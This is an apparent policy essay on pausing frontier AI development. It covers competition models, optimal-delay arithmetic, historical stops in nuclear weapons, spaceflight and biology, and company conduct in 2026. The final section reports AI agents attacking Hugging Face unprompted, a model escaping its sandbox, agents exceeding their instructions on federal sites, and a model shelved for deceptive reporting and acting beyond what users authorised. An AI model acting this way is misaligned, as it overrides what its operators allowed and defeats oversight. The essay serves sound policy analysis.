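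The figures for three racing companies are inputs to the model. Gan takes them from judgements in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the group behind *AI 2027*, and sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces them. If he starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%. The finding that a common rule reduces risk is more reliable than the estimate of how much.

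The common rule in this model is the pace that maximises the companies' joint pay-off. An owner of all three companies would choose the same pace, so a merger and a binding rule give the same result. The model supports the view that somebody must set the pace for everyone, but it gives no reason to prefer a single project. The last row of the table matters more for a national project, because most of the benefit disappears if a foreign rival limits the delay to a year, however well the domestic companies coordinate.

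### Three illustrations with invented numbers

The first illustration adds an agreement to the earlier comparison of a lone leader with a merged project. In it, domestic rivals are two months behind the leader and a foreign rival is eight months behind.

| Who stops | Months before somebody passes the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader alone | 2 |
| A project that merges all the domestic developers | 8 |
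| All the domestic developers, under an agreement that holds | 8 |
| The same, but one domestic rival secretly carries on from the first day | 2 |

Leaving aside any gain from pooling compute, the merger has no advantage over an agreement that holds. The case for it therefore depends on how likely the agreement is to fail, which depends on how quickly others would notice cheating.

"Eight months behind" can mean how long ago the leader was at the follower's level or how long the follower will take to catch up, and the two can differ. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind by the first measure and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute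 as the leader does more of its own research and needs only 4.4 months. The same apparent gap can therefore allow pauses of very different lengths.

In the second illustration, automated research triples the pace of a follower that is twelve months behind, so the leader can stop for only four months.

That assumes the follower's pace triples at once. A follower a year behind may not have models that can automate its research until it is close to the threshold. If it makes the first nine months of progress at the old pace and the last three at triple pace, it reaches the threshold in ten months. Stealing the leader's model would cut that to closer to four months, or even less. A developer that plans a long pause therefore needs both to know what its rivals' internal models can do and to protect its own.

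The third illustration is about willingness. Four developers each have a 0.8 chance of stopping at the threshold, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all four stop is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A single project does better than the four only if its chance of stopping is above 0.41. If merging the four produced a project as willing to stop as each of them had been, that chance would be 0.8. But a merger changes who decides, and the chance might well be below 0.41 for a project that a government set up to win a race.

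The figure of 0.41 assumes that the four developers decide independently, which is doubtful. If each still has a 0.8 chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop could be as high as 0.8, if they always decide alike, or as low as 0.2, if no two ever refuse on the same occasion. An agreement makes their decisions depend on each other, because a company that would never stop alone may stop if the other three do. It can also make each company more willing to stop. But the same dependence can end a pause, since one company's refusal may lead the others to refuse too. To improve on an agreement, a single project would have to be more likely to stop than all four companies are under that agreement, and their chance may be well above or below 0.41.

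### How long it is worth waiting

The work above treats time as something to gain, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much of it people should want. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

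On those assumptions, launching at once beats never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The launch is worth it at any risk below 97%. Of course, nobody has to choose between now and never. Waiting lets safety research lower the risk, but people keep dying of other causes, at a rate of about 2.5% a year. It is worth waiting for as long as another year of safety work removes more than roughly two percentage points of risk. The best delay is

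t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. For two starting risks, the formula gives:

| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Best delay, starting risk 20% | Best delay, starting risk 80% |
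|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

When the starting risk is moderate, very slow safety progress favours a short wait because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because the work is soon done. Long delays are worthwhile only when the starting risk is high.

Bostrom then lets the pace of safety work vary, because he expects researchers to achieve most once they have AGI itself to study and to help them. He assumes that safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months after AGI becomes available, fast for about a year, back at its earlier, moderate pace for several years, and very slow after that. A month's wait therefore improves safety more just after AGI becomes available than before it or long after. In many of his settings, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift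 to harbor, slow to berth", is to pause at that point for some months or a few years, and often to move faster beforehand.

He also shows that a pause of fixed length is worse than one that responds to evidence. When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

Bostrom's pause comes after AGI exists and before full deployment, which is later than advocates of stopping before automated research have in mind. His model also assumes that the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. If a system can escape its developer's control during training or internal use, moving quickly to AGI and pausing there is much less attractive. The model leaves out future generations too, which matters a great deal. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that, for somebody who counts everyone who might ever live, even very long delays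 could be right if they lower the risk of extinction. So although the case for pausing late is fairly robust, the case for pausing briefly depends on whose lives are counted.

### How a badly run pause does harm

A pause can also backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes with less oversight, and a state that enforces a pause strictly might keep its enforcement powers afterwards.

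Bostrom considers a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer pauses alone and uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which leaves little time for one. A pause imposed by governments can last longer but carries more of the dangers described above.

One of those dangers bears directly on a single project: whoever controls the launch may keep postponing it. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. If a merger removes the competitive pressure to rush, it also removes the pressure to resume after a pause. People who think any delay is good won't mind, but on Bostrom's assumptions endless delay could lead to a great many deaths.

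### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause

A common objection to pausing is that capability will jump when the pause ends, because factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas in the meantime. The world would then miss the chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause can do harm. If compute doubles every six months, developers have four times as much after a one-year pause and sixteen times as much after two years.

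One reply is that faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) separates the danger of having a model at a given capability level, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a more capable one. If the second danger depends only on how far capability advances, moving quickly through the later levels reduces the total danger because developers spend less time at each. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, from 75%, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. A pause that starts after about month 13 of the 18-month period raises the chance, because the model developers already have is by then dangerous to keep.

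The objectors worry most that a rapid series of steps may be riskier than the same steps taken slowly, and this reply assumes that it isn't. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly could add to the risk if risk rises more than proportionally with speed.

A more convincing reply is that a developer does not have to use the chips it accumulates during a pause to catch up. Suppose it used half its compute for capability research before a one-year pause and has four times as much compute afterwards. An eighth of the new total then does as much research as the old half. The developer can follow its original path one year late and put the rest of its compute into safety research. In Gan's model, a year of pure safety research followed by such a restart cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when safety work is only about 70% as productive as in his main estimate. But customers would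 get nothing from the developer until month 30, which few companies could survive.

A single project's advantage over a loose agreement to stop comes when development restarts. Once a pause ends, separate companies have a strong incentive to use all their chips immediately, while a single project can choose to resume more slowly. An agreement can do the same only if it also limits how fast companies resume. Neither arrangement binds a foreign rival that hasn't joined.

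Ideas are harder to deal with than chips. In Gan's model, capability research stops when it gets no compute. In practice, some research continues after training stops, and restricting internal use would slow the build-up of ideas but not end it.

Growing compute also makes a pause harder to sustain. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, the time the follower would need to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, because a secret effort would have more chips. Each country then needs closer monitoring to be sure of reacting in time. In his main example, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while verified safety research by both countries during the pause extends it to about 25 months. By slowing the growth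 of compute, limits on new chips would make the agreement last longer and leave less to catch up with when it ends.

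## Historical cases in which projects had a reason to stop

The models above assume that a developer without rivals will stop wherever stopping serves its own interests. A few real projects have had a good reason to stop, and some of them had no close rivals. The Manhattan Project, the American hydrogen bomb programme and NASA's crewed spaceflight were single projects run by one state. For comparison, competing biologists agreed to stop certain experiments in 1974, and the nuclear powers stopped testing their weapons in 1958.

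### The atomic bomb without a German rival

Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb with British help, joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Only the physicist Joseph Rotblat then left on moral grounds, according to John Holdren's obituary *Retrospective*.

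In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that the work had by then lost its purpose for him. He had already been shocked in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers at Los Alamos, where the scientists were designing the bomb, produced a thick file accusing him of spying. He showed that the conversations in it were invented. The head of intelligence still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they did not hear his argument when it might have influenced them.

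He later asked why the others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right and would discuss the bomb's use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let someone else decide. He was the only one who left, and he was recalling this forty years later, but the historical study *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) also finds that virtually no scientist challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat.

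The Manhattan Project's scientists could not have stopped it, and the officials who could had another reason to continue. On 31 May 1945, about three weeks after Germany surrendered, a committee advising the Secretary of War discussed postwar atomic policy. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to "push ahead as fast as possible in production and research" to keep the United States ahead, while also trying to improve relations with Russia. The minutes record general agreement.

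The scientists' best-known protest came eleven days later from the project's Chicago laboratory. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. They thought other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and that an arms race would begin in earnest the morning after the first demonstration. They argued that even someone with no hope of an international agreement should therefore want to delay the demonstration, because the United States could use the time to build up a stockpile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, so their estimate of the lead was about right.

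The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that the committee advising the Secretary of War had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The committee reaffirmed that view after the protest. According to Gnomon Chronicles' *Franck Report (nonfiction)*, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition in July against using the bomb, which the physicist Leo Szilard had organised. The petition also failed, and the work never paused.

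Franck's group asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but it didn't ask the project to stop building it. Rotblat seems to have been almost alone in thinking that Germany's failure was a reason to stop. The case is therefore poor evidence about how a single project responds to a serious proposal for a pause, but better evidence that a project can continue after the race that justified it is over. Officials who had begun the work to beat Germany continued it to defeat Japan and stay ahead of the Soviet Union. If a government set up an AI project to beat China, news that China had fallen far behind might not slow the project much.

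Physicists on the project also considered one catastrophic accident, after Edward Teller's first rough calculations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. Galison and Bernstein report that better calculations had removed the worry by the time of a conference in the summer of 1942. Because this reassuring answer came early, nobody had to decide whether to continue without knowing the risk.

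### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in forms of hydrogen, and its power has no natural limit because the builder can always add more fuel. Los Alamos gave it a low priority during the war. After the Soviet test of August 1949, several American scientists called for a crash programme.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers about developing a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met in late October, and none of the eight members present supported the idea. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but objected that it would be useful mainly for killing civilians on a vast scale. Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it.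 The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought existing instruments would very probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

The six also answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway. They wrote that an American programme wouldn't deter the Soviets from trying, and that if the Soviets ever used such a weapon, the United States could reply just as effectively with its existing stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, they thought the United States would lose little by coming second. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

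Three of the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners also opposed the crash programme. But the decision was President Truman's, as the commission acknowledged in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman appointed a committee of three: David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who was against the bomb; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who was for it; and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, who had the deciding voice. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer but was not persuaded. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" he asked, as an associate remembered it.

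By January 1950 nearly all the pressure on Truman was to build the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon and the United States not to. Senators called for it in public, and a Democrat on the congressional atomic energy committee threatened to attack the president from the floor of Congress unless he approved it. Two of the commissioners who had opposed the bomb began to waver. On 31 January the committee of three recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal was reluctant, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein call his decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his concern about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson.

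Existing research continued during the three months between the advice and the decision, so there was no pause. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950, Truman Library), Truman said that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy. Although the United States had only one nuclear weapons programme, Truman still made stopping depend on an agreement with the country's foreign rival.

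Truman had forbidden officials and scientific advisers to discuss the bomb in public, and many of its opponents blamed this secrecy for their defeat. An open debate probably would not have stopped the bomb, but it might have produced a delay for negotiation, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had asked for. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% supported building the bomb and 18% did not, but about half said they would rather have tried for an agreement with the Soviets first.

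In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York judged in hindsight that the advice Truman rejected, against developing the bomb, was basically correct. If he is right, the United States could safely have waited. But York knew what the Soviets had gone on to do, which Truman could not know when he decided.

### NASA before and after two disasters

NASA has halted its crewed flights for long periods, and on one occasion failed to delay a launch by a few hours. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and the inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it once the fire raised the pressure. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA had classed the rehearsal as non-hazardous and made no provision for a rescue,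 according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences wrote in its *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) that the only explanation it could find for this was that years of success with pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

James Webb, the head of NASA, declared at once that the accident was "not going to be permitted to stop the program", but it did stop crewed flights. A review board began work the next day and delivered a 3,000-page report in April. Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened in three seconds and removed much of the flammable material. The Houston centre also set up a safety office that reported to the centre's director and was independent of the Apollo programme office. In May 1967, NASA hoped to fly a crew by the following spring, but more than 18 months passed after the accident before anyone flew, according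 to *Apollo 1*, an account on Space.com.

NASA was racing the Soviet Union to the moon and had President Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade. Competition did not prevent a long stop once everybody could see why the spacecraft was unsafe. The stop was easier to accept because it covered only the part of the programme that put crews at risk. NASA kept launching uncrewed test rockets during the halt, and it landed astronauts on the moon in July 1969.

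No competitor would have overtaken the space shuttle Challenger because of a short delay. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise that the joint was faulty, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted the risk. After a seal was damaged in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed a restriction on further launches, but then waived it for six flights in a row.

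On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The coldest booster seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and one of them had leaked badly. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. A senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break. During the next half hour, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they came back with a recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke up shortly after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

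Robert Lund, the head of engineering, later told the Presidential Commission that NASA usually made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready, but that evening his team felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Four senior officials testified that nobody had told them of the engineers' objections, and one of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer.

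Thiokol had at first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, but accepting the reason for waiting would have meant applying a 53-degree limit to later launches too. Commission investigators said Mulloy had complained that NASA wouldn't be able to launch until April. People who agree that a system is too dangerous today may have to agree that it will be too dangerous next month, which gives them a reason to resist the evidence.

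NASA had called off the launch the day before without such an argument, because everyone accepted crosswinds as a reason to wait. The official launch criteria contained no 53-degree limit for the seals, so the engineers had to argue for one the night before liftoff. This somewhat supports fixing capability thresholds in advance, although the waivers of 1985 show that a manager can set a limit and then ignore it.

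After the disaster, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, according to AmericaSpace's *Americans Return to Space* (2023). Engineers redesigned the joint, and NASA made more than 200 modifications to Discovery, the shuttle that flew next.

### How competing biologists stopped

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg of Stanford University was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned him to object, and that autumn, after consulting others, Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 a new enzyme had made it easy to splice DNA from any source. Participants at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to look into the hazards, and the academy gave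 the job to Berg.

Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives a detailed account of the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In July 1974, Berg's small group asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The group asked only that scientists think carefully before inserting other animal DNA into bacteria, and most of molecular biology could carry on.

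Nobody had fallen ill, and Berg's group had no power to order anyone to stop. The field was also competitive. When a young virologist withheld some hybrid viruses in 1971, partly for safety reasons, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told him all the ways he could force him to hand them over. Watson was among those who called for the moratorium three years later. While it was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. Scientists everywhere still observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

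Several things probably made that easier. The field was small, and its leading members knew one another. Many of them, including some in Europe, depended on NIH grants. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so they had little to gain from breaking the moratorium in secret. The stop was also narrow, and Berg's group had asked for a conference early the following year to decide what to do next. AI companies have more money at stake and can profit from results they never publish.

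About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, around 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned them that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. After three and a half days they agreed on how research could resume, ending a complete stop that had lasted about seven months. People sometimes date the moratorium from 1974 to 1976 because the conference led to formal NIH guidelines in 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia notes.

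The biologists found it harder to satisfy everyone else. In the years that followed, town councils, state legislatures and Congress argued over whether to restrict the research, and some opponents sued to ban it. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations. The scientists had alerted the public to a danger and then largely decided among themselves when it was safe enough to continue.

### How the nuclear powers stopped testing

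The governments in the nuclear test moratorium distrusted each other far more than the biologists did. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests. Radioactive fallout became a worldwide worry after an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died. President Eisenhower also disliked how the tests made his country look. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained to his advisers, according to documents introduced in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

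Eisenhower's government was divided. The Pentagon and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. At the end of March 1958, the Soviets announced that they were stopping on their own, which put pressure on Washington to respond. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be monitored. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. The next day, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did. All three countries ran some last tests in September and October, then stopped.

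The moratorium lasted about 34 months. During that time the governments failed to negotiate a permanent ban, mainly because they disagreed over inspection. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets wanted a veto over such visits. American negotiators also received new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had believed. The data were wrong, but critics of the moratorium used such doubts to argue that no ban could work. In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement at that month's summit.

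On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been under pressure from his military. He said publicly that Western threats of war had forced him to resume, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere.

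The negotiators had argued for years about how to detect secret violations, but the moratorium ended when the Soviets resumed testing openly. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two competitors can stop if each sees quickly when the other has started again. The United States saw the Soviet resumption immediately but could only respond by resuming its own tests. Better monitoring of explosions would not have saved the moratorium. Inspectors who noticed the preparations might have given the United States some warning, but the Soviets would still have had their reasons to resume.

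The pause also hadn't restricted weapons design or production. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, almost as many as all three powers had tested in the atmosphere in the six years before the moratorium. Some of this was probably work that had piled up during the pause, and critics of an AI pause expect accumulated chips and ideas to have the same effect. In August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It ended their atmospheric tests and much of the fallout, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued.

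### Whether single projects stop only after disasters

The episodes contain seven decisions about whether to stop:

| Decision | Harm already done | Length of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Single project: atomic bomb, 1944–45 | None | None |
| Single project: hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | None | None |
| Single project: Challenger, the night before launch | None | None |
| Single project: NASA after the Apollo 1 fire | Three deaths | More than 18 months |
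| Single project: NASA after Challenger | Seven deaths | 32 months |
| Agreement: recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | About 7 months |
| Agreement: nuclear tests, 1958 | Fallout | About 34 months |

The single projects stopped after both disasters, but not after any of the three serious warnings that came before harm had occurred. This fits the suspicion that such projects stop only after a disaster, but it is very weak evidence. Even if single projects had a 50% chance of stopping after each serious warning, they would continue after all three one time in eight.

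The choice of cases also distorts the pattern. Historians write about Challenger because the shuttle was destroyed. If Thiokol's managers had supported their engineers, NASA would have launched on a warmer day, and hardly anyone would remember the argument. The day before, a single project also stopped before any harm when crosswinds delayed the launch, and that delay is known today only because of the disaster that followed. Agreements have the opposite problem, because the table omits those that governments failed to reach. In 1946, for example, American officials drew up a plan for the international control of atomic energy, but four years later Truman was still waiting for a workable plan.

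The pattern may depend less on the number of developers than on whether the people who saw the danger had the authority to stop the work. Until a disaster proves that a danger is real, somebody has to persuade the people in charge, who usually have reasons to doubt it. In the single projects that carried on, the experts who saw the danger could only give advice. Oppenheimer's committee advised a commission that advised a president, and Thiokol's engineers advised managers who wanted to keep a customer. Berg and his colleagues understood the danger and also ran the laboratories, so they could stop their own work. If this explanation is right, a single AI project might stop before a disaster if its safety experts had the authority to halt it. Separate companies might fail to stop, as NASA did, if their experts could only give advice.

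If projects stop only after disasters, that would matter more for AI than it did for spaceflight. After the Apollo fire and the loss of Challenger, NASA could examine the wreckage and take as much time as it needed. A developer that loses control of a very capable AI system may not get the chance to investigate and try again.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The reasons for stopping differed. The hydrogen bomb was dangerous mainly because its owner might use it, and Truman wanted it partly because it was so destructive. His refusal to stop is therefore weak evidence about a project whose product might harm its owner, which would have a selfish reason for caution. NASA is a better comparison in this respect, since nobody there wanted the shuttle to fail. Its managers launched because they didn't believe it would. The recombinant DNA case is the closest to losing control of an AI, because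 the biologists feared that something able to reproduce would escape from the laboratory.

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere can be detected from another continent, while AI training takes place inside data centres and needs other methods of verification. Nuclear weapons also don't help design their successors, so a state that broke the test moratorium gained some months of testing. A developer that broke an AI pause while its systems were automating research might gain a lead that kept growing.

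In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons now dominate the debate about AI and are leading policy astray. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks that people who draw the comparison have neglected who has the authority to decide, how safety differs between the two technologies, and the effects of the Manhattan Project framing itself. She wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

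She points out that a nuclear weapon kills when somebody launches it, while a released AI model does its damage later, through the many people who misuse it. This difference matters more for public release than for training, where the main worry is loss of control. The history better supports her worry about the Manhattan Project framing. Officials who model AI efforts on that project usually want to copy its speed, and the project's leaders kept going after their original rival had dropped out.

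Gibbons does find the comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide, almost alone, to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. She thinks it is dangerous in both cases to leave so much to one person. Merging the companies would leave even fewer people to make such decisions, including when to end a pause.

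## How competing AI companies have acted since 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Some AI companies saw no reason to pause in 2023 and wouldn't have paused even without rivals, so the letter's failure doesn't prove that competitors can't stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a pause made little sense then because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been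 like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The events of 2026 are a better test, because by then the heads of the same companies said they wanted to slow down.

### Asking for the means to slow down

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both discussing the pace of development, but they disagreed about who should control it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to explore the matter with others and "take actions" to help build the systems for a credible pause, but gave no further details. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules.

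The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included some with a large say in what their companies train, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government for help but did not announce that they would stop anything themselves.

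In personal comments, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone. Zhao thought that slowing down would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Many people close to AI development accept the premise that a company can't slow down alone. Their view deserves weight, but it is convenient for them, because anyone who believes that stopping alone is impossible doesn't have to decide whether to do it.

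### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

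He proposed three steps, which need not be taken strictly in order. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who could report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and would need some legal help from governments to do so. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

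Embedded evaluators were the only measure that one company could introduce alone, and Anthropic committed to them at once. It had begun working with some by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Letting evaluators in doesn't slow a company down, but it helps its rivals trust a later promise to slow down.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis also called for slower development that September, but this committed them to little as long as each company was waiting for assurance that the others would slow down too. Amodei's essay is consistent with that position. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a company that slows down alone has no guarantee of keeping that advantage.

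### OpenAI stops training and shelves a model

OpenAI halted training twice in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. One halt came in July, after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In mid-August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, and that it had shifted resources towards safety.

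The other halt became public in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Some had found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Others had taken freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

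A different incident led to the September halt, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A research model inside OpenAI had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. On 1 October, it resumed internal use and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The halt had become public less than a week before, although some of the work may have stopped earlier in September. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training.

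This halt was more like NASA's repair of the Apollo capsule than a pause at a capability threshold. OpenAI found a particular fault and resumed after adding safeguards against it. Such a halt works well if the danger lies in a badly configured computer, but helps much less if the model itself would misuse any access it got, since nobody knows how long that would take to fix.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what users had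 authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

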